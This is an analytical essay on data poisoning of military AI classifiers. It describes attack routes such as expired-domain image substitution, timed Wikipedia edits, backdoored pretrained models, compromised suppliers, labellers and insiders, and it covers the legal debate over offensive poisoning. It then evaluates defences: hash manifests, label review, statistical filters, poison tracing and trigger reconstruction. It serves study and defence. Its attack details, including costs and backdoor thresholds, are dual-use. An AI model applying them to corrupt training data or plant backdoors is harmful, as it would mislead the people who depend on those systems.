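Fawkes users can poison a face recogniser because they supply the photographs themselves. An air force that wants an opponent's classifier to miss one of its fighters rarely supplies the training data, so it has to get altered images, labels or models past the opponent's developers and suppliers. It may never learn whether the opponent used them.

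A military system can depend on many outside parties. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis for the US Marine Corps University, describes how the US Maven project began in 2017 by helping analysts process military video. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, its descendant, the Maven Smart System, searches satellite images, drone and sensor data, social media and information from data brokers. This material becomes training data only if developers keep it for retraining, but a model trained on it inherits the weaknesses of every source.

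### Public images and pretrained models

The developers of the aircraft classifier might start with a network that someone else trained on pictures from the web, then retrain it on their own 50,000 photographs. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies often adapt public models in this way, so one altered model could affect many agencies. Anyone can upload a model to a public repository, and an attacker can give it a name almost identical to a trusted one. Using commercial suppliers gives more people access. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes how the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, runs on Amazon's servers and uses outside models.

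A backdoor in a pretrained network is more likely to survive retraining than a failure on ordinary photographs. If the network had learned to classify the fighter as an airliner, retraining it on the developers' 500 correctly labelled photographs of the fighter would probably undo much of the damage. The same retraining would do less to remove a backdoor, which partly survived retraining in the road-sign experiments by Gu and colleagues.

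### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker can also alter the web pictures that a pretrained network learns from. Many large image collections contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some site owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy those names and put different pictures at the old addresses without changing the list or its captions.

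In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, showed that an attacker could replace 0.01% of a dataset for about $60, according to Hershkovitz.

In a collection of 400 million pictures, 0.01% is 40,000 pictures, which would cost an attacker about 0.15 cents each. But someone who buys a domain can't choose the captions that already point to it. If one caption in 1,000 mentioned an airliner, the attacker could put about 40 pictures of the fighter under airliner captions. If the fighter appeared with a correct caption once in every 100,000 pictures, the collection would hold 4,000 correct examples, and 40 wrong ones would have little effect. Domains that once hosted aviation photographs would be far more useful to this attacker. A maintainer who can't check every address should therefore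 start with sites on the subjects where a mistake would matter most.

Carlini and colleagues' other method exploits the Wikipedia snapshots that many language models train on. Editors often remove false text quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever is on the page when it is copied. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just beforehand, leaving editors too little time to respond. Hershkovitz writes that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents, and up to 6% or 7% of its tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The two shares can differ because articles vary in length, and he gives no cost for either. Altered text could mislead a language model that helps analysts, but it would probably not affect how a classifier trained on labelled photographs recognises aircraft.

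Developers can detect replaced pictures if the list includes a digital fingerprint of each original, because a substitute will not match it. Copies downloaded before a domain expired are also safe from this attack. Three years after the demonstration, Hershkovitz still describes both methods as working threats. He discusses cryptographic checks as a defence, but in his account of the attacks he doesn't say which datasets have adopted them.

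### Suppliers, labellers and insiders

Developers can buy photographs and satellite images instead of collecting their own. The supplier's employees, or someone who breaks into its network, could alter or withhold pictures of one aircraft type. Hershkovitz points out that a data broker may sell the same corrupted material to many customers. If two developers had bought the same pictures, comparing their models would not reveal the fault. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. His article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), appeared on Articles of War, a website of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

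After delivery, software usually crops, resizes or compresses the images. Hershkovitz warns that an attacker who controls this software, or the storage behind it, can insert poison at that stage. An auditor who examines only the delivered files would miss it, so someone also needs to examine the images that the training program reads.

The damage that malicious labelling contractors can do depends largely on who decides which images each person labels. Suppose 100 contractors label 500 images each, and five of them work for an attacker. If managers assign images at random, the five will receive about 25 of the 500 fighter photographs and could mislabel 5% of the class. If contractors choose their own images, the five could take every fighter photograph. Having three people label each image and using the majority's answer would also help, because with random assignment the five would be in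 the majority on only about three of the fighter photographs.

Hershkovitz suggests that 3% to 5% of labellers acting together could significantly change a model's behaviour. That is plausible if they can choose what to label, as he says dishonest workers on some crowdsourcing platforms do, but much less plausible for a single class if tasks are assigned at random. He also cites research that found 25% to 35% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to be suspicious or unreliable. But careless workers are a smaller threat to any one class, because their errors are spread across many classes.

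An employee with direct access to the training data can poison it however managers assign the work. Conti considers using a compromised engineer the hardest and riskiest way to poison an opponent's model, but also the most likely to succeed. According to Hershkovitz, employees with a grievance tend to cause obvious damage, while those recruited by a foreign intelligence service may add subtle faults meant to last. He also warns that attackers can gain an insider's access by taking control of an AI agent that collects and sorts an organisation's data.

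### Data from the field

If developers later retrain the classifier on photographs from operations, the opponent can influence the data without having access to it, because its own aircraft are in the pictures. It could keep one variant out of sight, so that the developers have no examples of it. It could fly a type only from certain airfields, so that the model learns to rely on the background. It could also display decoys that honest analysts label as real aircraft. These tactics resemble ordinary military concealment. They would be hard to sustain, because the opponent would have to keep up the pretence while the developers collected data, then behave differently when it wanted the model to fail.

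Some labels for field data may come from the model itself. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, users of that system can check labels produced by other Maven AI systems. If developers train on these checked labels, a poisoned model's errors could pass into the next model unless users catch them.

Suppose 150 of the 500 original fighter labels are wrong, and the resulting model calls 120 of 200 new fighter photographs airliners. If analysts correct half of those mistakes, 60 of the 200 new labels are wrong, the same 30% as before. If they correct three-quarters, the share of wrong labels across all 700 fighter photographs falls to about 26%, but if they correct only a quarter, it rises to about 34%. Analysts who are short of time and used to trusting the model could therefore make the problem worse.

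### The public record

None of the works discussed here documents a confirmed poisoning of a military classifier. Hershkovitz presents four prominent "real-world" cases, but two are research demonstrations and none involves a military system.

| Case | What happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users fed Microsoft's chatbot offensive messages, and within 16 hours it was producing its own | Real attack on a chatbot |
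| Warfarin, 2018 | Researchers corrupted data for a model that predicts doses of a blood thinner, which changed the doses of 75% of patients by 93% on average | Experiment |
| Web datasets, 2023 | Researchers showed how to alter Wikipedia snapshots and collections of web pictures | Demonstration |
| Pravda network, since 2021 | A Russian-linked network placed over 1,900 links to its sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia | Real campaign, but with no proven effect on a trained model |

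Hershkovitz claims that the Pravda campaign successfully poisoned AI training data, citing the links and the failure of several chatbots to warn users about the network's content. The links show that someone placed the material where developers might collect it, but not that training on it changed a model. A chatbot can also find such material by searching the web to answer a question. The closest real case to hiding one kind of object is still the VirusTotal incident described by Vassilev and colleagues, in which someone submitted altered samples of a single ransomware family.

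Some of Hershkovitz's other evidence is weaker than it first appears. He says investigators have traced several recent incidents to state-linked contractors, but he names none of them, and the works he cites are mostly experiments and surveys. In his section on military systems, he uses a sticker on a stop sign to illustrate how a trigger activates hidden poison, but the experiment he cites was on evasion, so the sticker caused the error without any poisoned training data. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes a more careful claim, listing data poisoning among failures that researchers have observed in experiments and that could plausibly affect military systems.

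American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear components bound for Iran, according to a CNN report relayed in Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*. The analyst used AI again to turn the chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence briefing, and commanders approved the boarding before someone stopped it at the last minute. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* cites the incident when warning that militaries expose themselves to corrupted data by mixing secret intelligence with commercial and public sources, but nobody had tampered with the data in the account Business Today gives.

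Business Today also describes a fatal failure that involved no attacker, an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 civilians. Years earlier, an analyst had recorded that the former naval site was now a school, but the software that held the note was not connected to the main target database. Incidents like these show how much harm bad information can do, but they are not evidence of poisoning.

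The lack of a confirmed case is also only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A military that found poison in its data would have good reasons to keep quiet, and so would the attacker. If each case had a one in ten chance of becoming public, five independent cases would all stay secret 59% of the time. Tech Brew reports that in tests by the US military, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly only about 60% of the time. With that many ordinary errors, the victim might never notice that the system recognised one type of vehicle badly. Secrecy leaves open whether attacks have happened, but it doesn't support Hershkovitz's description of data poisoning as "an operational threat" for military classifiers.

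### How serious the threat is

Those who consider poisoning a serious threat argue that it requires few resources. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, called most attacks on AI systems "fairly easy to mount", as quoted in ITPro's *Hackers are deliberately "poisoning" AI systems to make them malfunction*. She added that they require little knowledge of the system, although she was discussing several kinds of attack, including evasion. Conti argues that an attacker needs few resources to poison data, while a defender needs substantial resources to find and repair the damage. Hershkovitz cites research in which as few as 250 documents planted a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters.

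A 2022 report by the American research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence applications than academic research implies. These attacks require a lot of knowledge, some rely on impractical routes, and cheaper methods often work better. Many researchers use "adversarial attack" mainly to mean evasion, so this conclusion may apply less well to poisoning.

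*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also says that academic attacks may fail in real conditions. It considers ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems often more practical for someone who already has access to the network. An intruder on an air force's training server might replace the finished model instead of poisoning its training data.

Much of this disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. The $60 in Carlini and colleagues' study pays for placing pictures in a collection, with no guarantee that they will affect a model. The 250 documents planted a backdoor, which doesn't have to outweigh correctly labelled examples the way an attack on ordinary photographs does. Even a backdoor can require a lot of poisoned data, since the TNO attack worked on a large share of patched images only when 30% to 40% of the training images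 were poisoned.

An outsider also doesn't know how many correct photographs the developers have, which labels they use or when they will retrain, and usually can't test the result. An insider may know all of this. Access therefore affects the cost of a successful attack more than the price of the data does, which is consistent with Conti's view that a compromised engineer offers the best chance of success.

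Sources also disagree about the possible consequences. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned models could miss enemy forces or cause attacks on friendly ones. He thinks satellite systems are especially vulnerable because their results are hard to check on the ground, so a poisoned classifier might go unnoticed for months. RAND finds that combining different sensors, sampling rates and image resolutions reduces the risk from adversarial attacks. For example, if a photo classifier labels a fighter as an airliner, the aircraft might still have a fighter's radar signature, and no airline's flight plan would match its position. Such checks help less if the other systems were trained on data from the same corrupted source, or if an operator relies on one classifier alone.

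### Poisoning as a weapon

Conti proposes that the United States poison its opponents' military AI. He gives the example of drones trained to recognise enemy vehicles, which might then misidentify American ones. Strom had already urged the US military in 2021 to invest in ways of deceiving machine learning, and had compared poisoning with evasion on simulated data. Conti adds a legal basis for poisoning, which he would treat as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. This requires a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress. The operation could take place in peacetime, before the opponent put the model into service.

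Conti thinks the most effective way to deliver poisoned data may be through a human source in a foreign laboratory, contractor or data store. He sees an opportunity because more than 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for AI doctorates stay after graduating. But those who stay are not working in Chinese military laboratories, so the figure is poor evidence that such sources would be available.

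He also acknowledges that poisoning might make misidentification more likely but could not guarantee it. An opponent might keep using a damaged system, blame the United States if it killed civilians, or poison American models in return. To limit the harm, he would apply principles from the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, attacking only military models and designing triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations. This precision is hard to achieve. Yang and colleagues found that some of their triggers also hid other authors' malware.

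Such an operation could be authorised under domestic law and still be unlawful under international law. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen consider the poisoning of data used in Chinese AI research. They think it is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits, though they accept that some cyber sabotage could. They also think it could break the rule against intervention if the United States used it to coerce China over matters that international law leaves each state to decide. Their analysis depends more on the intended result than on the corruption of the data. They say they are not advocating these operations.

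Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, explains in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, does not govern poisoning that takes place before a conflict begins. If the model fails during a later war, the law covers how its owner uses it, but not the earlier poisoning. Human rights law may apply where the harm to civilian systems is foreseeable, but it has limits across borders and requires identifying who was responsible.

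White also distinguishes poisoning from traditional sabotage. Contaminated fuel soon damages the particular vehicles that use it, whereas corrupted data can stay unnoticed for years, and developers may reuse it in civilian systems that the attacker never meant to affect. Removing the data's influence from a trained model may be impossible.

He suggests applying the Martens Clause, an old provision meant to preserve basic humanitarian protection where no specific rule applies. The relevant questions would then be whether the attacker could foresee civilian harm, whether civilians depend on the system and whether the damage is reversible. He concedes that most lawyers confine the clause to armed conflict, and that it would not produce precise rules.

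Even during a war, the legal status of data is uncertain. *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, published in Articles of War, describes a workshop where participants debated whether data counts as an "object". The law protects civilian objects from attack. If data is not an object, that protection would not apply to the corruption of a civilian dataset unless the operation caused some other harm that the law covers.

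Poisoning could also make a crisis harder to control. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study commissioned by the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI may affect escalation, trust and attribution, and argues that researchers and governments have given these dangers little attention. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* does not see AI's vulnerabilities as fundamentally new, but it warns that foreign interference may be difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure in complex systems. A government could therefore dismiss an attack as a malfunction, or blame an opponent for a fault in its own model.

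Discovering the poison could also put civilian passengers at greater risk, even if the attacker had chosen a purely military system and meant only to protect military aircraft. If an air force learned during a crisis that its classifier had been labelling enemy fighters as airliners, it would have reason to doubt every airliner label, including the correct ones.

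## Checking the training data and its origin

Poison added after delivery is the easiest kind to rule out, because the developer can record exactly what data arrived and compare it with what the training program reads.

### Records of what arrived

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code, so a developer who keeps the code can tell whether an image has changed.

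Labels need the same protection, because relabelling leaves the image files unchanged. Developers often keep the labels in a manifest, a list of every image with its label and hash. The supplier signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this list. Without a signature, an attacker who changed a label could compute a new hash for the altered list.

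For large collections, Dahme proposes a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the examples into one. In his vehicle-sound data, the entry for each example is

$$\ell_i=\text{SHA-256}\big(\text{id}_i\,\|\,y_i\,\|\,h_i^{wav}\,\|\,h_i^{feat}\big)$$

Here $\text{id}_i$ identifies the example, $y_i$ is its label, the two h terms are the hashes of the recording and its spectrogram, and the bars mean the items are joined end to end. The program then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains.

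Suppose image 31,407 in the aircraft collection shows the fighter, and someone changes its label to "airliner". This changes the image's entry and every hash above it, through 16 levels up to the root. The root no longer matches the signed value, so the training program stops before it loads any data. An investigator who kept the original tree can follow the mismatched hashes down from the root and find the altered label without comparing all 50,000. Dahme also suggests publishing the root in a log that allows additions but no changes, so that an insider can't replace it unnoticed.

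These records show that the data hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that it was correct when signed. Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling company, which would sign its false labels like any others. The root would match, and training would go ahead. His conclusion that only defences of this kind are reliable is therefore too strong, and he says in his own comparison of controls that per-class scores detect relabelling. A signature still helps, because it identifies who supplied the false labels.

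### What official guidance asks for

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review this guidance.

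Several of its ten general practices, such as encryption and secure deletion, are ordinary information security. The first three are the most relevant to poisoning. Organisations should track where data came from, check hashes whenever they store or move it, and sign the original version. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and an append-only ledger should record it. If a developer permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version should get its own ledger entry, which would help expose poison inserted by processing software after delivery. The developer should also verify the database's certificate at each training run and, if the check fails, abandon the run and audit the whole database.

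The agencies want buyers to inspect datasets before accepting them and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. To guard against expired domains, they recommend that any list of web pictures include a hash of each original. Pages collected directly from the web have no original to compare with, so the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. For a rare aircraft, that rule would probably discard many genuine photographs that only one site published.

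Some of the advice is weaker against an attack on one class. The guidance suggests outnumbering the poison by adding slightly altered copies of existing examples. But if 350 images of the fighter have the right label and 150 have the wrong one, copying each image once gives 700 and 300, which is the same proportion. Adding new photographs with correct labels would help. The guidance also treats an abrupt change in performance as a sign of attack and a gradual one as a sign that conditions have drifted. This test can't reveal poisoning that happened before a model's first release, because there is no earlier performance to compare against.

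The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say that specifying precise methods is impractical for now. They advise organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

### Rechecking labels by hand

A signature says nothing about whether a label was right, so somebody has to look at the pictures. If a share η of the labels is wrong and a reviewer checks n images at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

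$$1-(1-\eta)^n$$

If 30% of the victim type's labels are wrong, ten checks find at least one error with a probability of 97%.

It matters where the ten images come from, though. A reviewer who opens the folder labelled with the fighter's name will find 350 correct images and no errors, because the 150 relabelled ones are now filed with the airliners, of which 1,250 are again assumed to be genuine.

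| Where the reviewer picks images | Wrong labels | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All images that really show the fighter | 150 of 500 | 9 |
| Images labelled as the fighter | 0 of 350 | No number is enough |
| Images labelled as airliners | 150 of 1,400 | 27 |
| The whole training set | 150 of 50,000 | About 1,000 |

The first row requires a way to find the fighter's images without using the training labels, such as the photographers' original notes. A reviewer who has no such record and doesn't know the destination class could check 27 images under each of the 40 labels, or 1,080 in all. If the destination class had 2,500 genuine images, the reviewer would need to check 52 images under that label.

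One wrong label doesn't prove an attack. If honest labellers get 3% of labels wrong, checking ten labels in clean data will find at least one error about a quarter of the time. Requiring two errors before suspecting an attack lowers the false alarm rate to about 3%. If an attack has corrupted 30% of the labels, this rule still detects it 85% of the time.

With independent double labelling, the developers don't have to guess where to look. A second person, preferably from another organisation, labels the images without seeing the first labels. Suppose the developers do this for 5,000 images chosen at random. About 50 will show the fighter, and about 15 of those will have the false label. If honest labellers disagree about 5% of images, there will also be about 250 ordinary disagreements, but only two or three of these should involve photographs of this fighter. Once someone sorts the disagreements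 by pairs of classes, the 15 images that one person called a fighter and the other an airliner will stand out.

Neither method works against clean-label poison, whose labels are correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons with altered pixels, which was close to chance.

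### What the statistical filters look for

Software can examine every image, but it needs a rule for what counts as suspicious. Jagielski and colleagues' theorem shows that some learners can't be protected automatically once a group has as many wrong labels as right ones. Below that level, filters differ in what they can detect.

Confident learning looks for labels that a model disagrees with. The developers might split the data into five parts and train five models, each on four parts, so that every image gets a prediction from a model that never saw it. Each class j then gets its own threshold, the average probability of j among the images $X_j$ that carry that label:

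$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}p(j\mid x)$$

The filter assigns an image to the most probable class among those whose thresholds it reaches, and flags the image if that class differs from its label.

If 150 of the 500 fighter images are relabelled as airliners, an ideal model gives a typical fighter image a 70% probability of being a fighter and 30% of being an airliner. The fighter threshold is then about 70% and the airliner threshold about 93%. The filter flags a typical relabelled image because it reaches the fighter threshold but not the airliner threshold. It misses relabelled images whose fighter probability is just below average. The filter still flags typical relabelled images when 300 are relabelled and the model gives them a higher probability of being airliners, because the fighter threshold falls with the model's confidence.

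The filter fails when the attacked type has no label of its own. In the classifier with ten broad classes, 100 added images make the labels for one type of fighter half right and half wrong. The model therefore gives images of that type a probability of about 50% for "fighter" and 50% for the false label. The threshold for "fighter" is about 97% because the other 1,900 fighters are unaffected. The images reach neither label's threshold, so the filter does not flag them. It also misses backdoors, because models trained on other marked images have learned to associate the mark with the false label and confidently predict it.

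Nearest-neighbour checks compare an image's label with the labels of the images whose features are most similar. Deep k-NN, as Han and colleagues describe it, flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. This suits feature collision, where the poisoned airliner images lie among the fighter images in feature space. Han and colleagues say the method has no advantage when attackers falsify labels, but it should still find false labels that are a minority among similar images. If 300 of the 500 fighter images had the wrong label, it would flag the 200 correctly labelled ones instead.

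Activation clustering takes the final-layer features of all images that share a label, divides them into two groups and flags the smaller one. A batch of fighter jets labelled as airliners, with or without a trigger, may well form such a group. But the method also divides clean classes, where the smaller group might be airliners photographed from below. In tests by Han and colleagues, it cut the success rate of one clean-label backdoor from 91% to 4% but barely affected another, whose success rate fell from 90% to 89%.

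Spectral signatures are a related method, which finds the direction v in which the features under one label vary most. Each image then gets the score

$$s_i=\big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the image's features and $\bar f$ is the average for its label. The filter removes the images with the highest scores. A trigger can push the features of all the poisoned images the same way, and then v points towards them. If day and night photographs differ more than clean and poisoned ones do, v points towards that difference instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that statistical filtering is only as good as the representation it works on.

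TRIM and SEVER were built to protect overall accuracy. TRIM trains a model, ranks all the examples by loss, discards the m highest and retrains on the rest, repeating until the selection stops changing. The user sets m, the presumed number of poisoned examples. SEVER also alternates between training and discarding, but it removes examples whose gradients are unusually large in one direction. Both can find a wrong label that the model has not yet learned, but once the model has learned it, the genuine examples fit badly instead. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a group of 20 genuine and 30 poisoned examples, where TRIM discarded genuine examples and made the damage worse.

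### How they did against an attack on one group

Jagielski and colleagues then tested TRIM and SEVER against their own attack, using face photographs and retraining only the network's last layer. They gave both filters the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender wouldn't know. The table gives target damage in percentage points when the poison was twice the size of the targeted group.

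| Group | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

On average, TRIM cut the damage by almost two-thirds and SEVER by almost half, which is better than the paper's discussion suggests. But TRIM did nothing for the fourth group, and the defender doesn't choose which group is attacked. TRIM's success on the first group is surprising, since wrong labels outnumbered correct ones there by two to one. With only the last layer retrained, the model probably couldn't fit all the poison, so the poison's loss stayed high enough for TRIM to find it. On film reviews with the same amount of poison, TRIM didn't reduce the damage when only BERT's last layers were retrained, and reduced it by about 8% when all its layers were.

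The two backdoor filters did worse. Each row below is for the group that the attack had damaged most.

| Data | Filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before (points) | Damage after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
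| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

In the first row, the filter discarded about 1,800 of some 7,000 photographs, including all of the roughly 40 poisoned ones. But damage to the group fell by only 3.4 points, or about one photograph in a test group of perhaps 35. Since no poison was left, the remaining damage must have come from the loss of genuine photographs or from chance. Error outside the group rose by 3.8 points. In the last row, the filter found a smaller share of the poison than it would have by discarding the same number of reviews at random.

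These experiments cover few groups and older filters, but newer methods have similar trouble with clean-label poison. Han and colleagues tested one of them, EPIC, against an attack called gradient matching. EPIC removed about 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images but caught only 60 of the 500 poisons. Xu and colleagues argue that attacks on single images leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data, which may be one reason these poisons are hard to find.

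### Genuine examples that look like poison

Images of a rare aircraft have few near neighbours, form a small cluster and often have a high loss, and the filters use these same signs to detect poison. Deep k-NN's default setting can make this worse, because it sets k to the number of images per class. In the aircraft collection the average is 1,250, but the fighter has only 500 images, so at most 499 of a fighter image's 1,250 nearest neighbours can be correctly labelled images of the fighter. If 500 of the others come from a similar type with more photographs, the filter flags the image, and it could flag every correctly labelled photograph of the fighter this way. A much smaller k would avoid the problem.

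Discarding those images affects the model as if an attacker had withheld them, so a filter could lower recall on a rare type even in a dataset that nobody had poisoned.

Developers can limit this by having people review the images the filter flags. Counting those images by label, and by aircraft type where the records allow it, shows whether the filter flags one group disproportionately. If it flags 2% of the whole collection but 40% of one type, someone should look at a few dozen of those images before deleting any. The images may be mislabeled, or they may be correctly labeled but unusual, such as the only photographs taken in snow.

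### From an error back to its cause

Filters search for poisoned training data without any information about the errors it causes. Once someone notices that the model has misclassified a particular fighter jet as an airliner, investigators can look for the training images that led to that error.

The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model without each image in turn, which for the aircraft classifier means 50,000 training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual shortcut, which needs only one trained model. If $x_a$ is the misclassified photograph and z is a training example, the influence of z is

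$$I(z,x_a)=-\nabla_\theta L(x_a)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This estimates how the loss on $x_a$ would change if training gave z slightly more weight. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how the other examples would limit the resulting change in the model.

Poisoned examples act together, so an estimate of the effect of slightly changing one example may not reliably predict the effect of removing 150. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, find that these estimates tend to be too small when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. They offer a corrected version and describe poison that it detects but the ordinary version misses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites similar problems in language models, where the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove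 or reweight the examples.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), some of whom developed Fawkes, met these difficulties too. In *Poison Forensics*, they used influence functions to look for the poison behind a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. Precision (the share of flagged images that were poison) and recall (the share of the poison they found) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

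Their own method searches for groups of images. For each training image, it calculates the gradient that would push the model towards having no opinion about that image, with equal probability for every class. Images with similar gradients affect the model in similar ways, so the method uses them to divide the collection into two clusters. It then makes the model forget one cluster, $D_1$, by a short round of extra training:

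$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{x\in D_1}\ell\big(F(x),\text{NULL}\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1}\ell\big(F(x),y\big)$$

NULL stands for the equal probabilities, and the second sum keeps the model accurate on everything else. If the model is at least as confident as before that the fighter is an airliner, the forgotten cluster did not cause the error, and the method sets it aside. The method then divides the remaining data and repeats the test until it cannot rule out any more.

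In the BadNets experiment, the model originally gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. This rose to about 98% after the model forgot an unpoisoned cluster and fell to 0.1% after it forgot a poisoned one. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Tracing one error took 11 minutes for the BadNets model on CIFAR-10 and over three hours for some attacks on ImageNet.

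Shan and colleagues also adapted existing filters to the same task. Spectral signatures did nearly as well as the tracing method on BadNets, but their precision fell to 43% when the trigger was a pair of glasses or another physical object. Deep k-NN had a precision of 49% against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. Attackers who tried to evade tracing mostly weakened their attack. One added 10,000 camouflage images, which lowered the tracing method's precision from 99.8% to 94.1% but cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

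High precision matters because the result may lead to an accusation. If the method flags 150 images, the provenance records show who labelled each one. A labeller who handled 1% of the collection but 140 of the 150 flagged images would come under strong suspicion, although someone using that labeller's stolen password could leave the same record.

The experiments covered backdoors and clean-label attacks on single inputs, but not the relabelling of a whole class, where the poison has no trigger and looks like genuine images of the victim class. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) extended tracing to federated learning, where the server has to identify malicious participants from the updates it stored during training. They also found that the 2022 method worked less well in ordinary centralised training when the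 classes were unequal in size, as they are in the aircraft collection, so rare classes may be a further difficulty.

Other recent work applies the idea more narrowly. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) looks for the smallest set of training labels that could have changed a given prediction. Someone could use this set to contest a decision. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) finds poisoned texts in databases that language models search, with over 97% accuracy. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, 2026) traces poisoned images by clustering their features.

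SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, starts after investigators have confirmed a few poisoned images. It compares every other training image i with a small set G of verified ones and computes

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)\big)}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, sim measures how similar two images' features are, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. The method removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, G contained only two poisons and two clean images from each of the ten classes. Against one version of gradient matching, SAGE found 480 of the 500 poisons and removed 897 images in all, while Deep k-NN found 39 and removed 225.

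The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 5% with SAGE and to 10% with Deep k-NN. Finding 39 of the 500 poisons seems too little to explain this drop, because Geiping and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet still worked with half their poison removed. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 90% with both filters, far more than the loss of 225 images could explain. The filtered and unfiltered models may have been trained differently, which could account for part of the apparent protection. The number of poisons found doesn't depend on any such difference, so it is the better evidence for SAGE.

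SAGE needs clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, SAGE discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when they took equal numbers from each class. For the aircraft collection, a balanced set would require verifying about 80 clean images, including two of the rare fighter.

All these methods require access to the training data, which a buyer of a finished model may not have. Tracing would also fail to find the cause if the attacker had withheld photographs or if the fault came from a pretrained network, because the relevant images would not be in the developer's collection.

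## Examining the trained model and limiting the damage during training

A buyer who receives only a finished model can still run it, study its parameters and retrain it. These steps are enough to find some backdoors, but they help much less against a model that misses the victim type in every photograph, unless the buyer has photographs of that type. A developer who controls the training can also limit in advance how much damage a few bad examples can do.

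### Reconstructing the trigger

Making a clean aircraft model label every photograph an airliner requires changing a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor, a small trigger such as a yellow square is enough. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this difference to test for backdoors. The auditor needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger.

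The auditor picks one label, $y_t$, and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. The pattern consists of colours Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

The search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|\quad\text{for } x\in X$$

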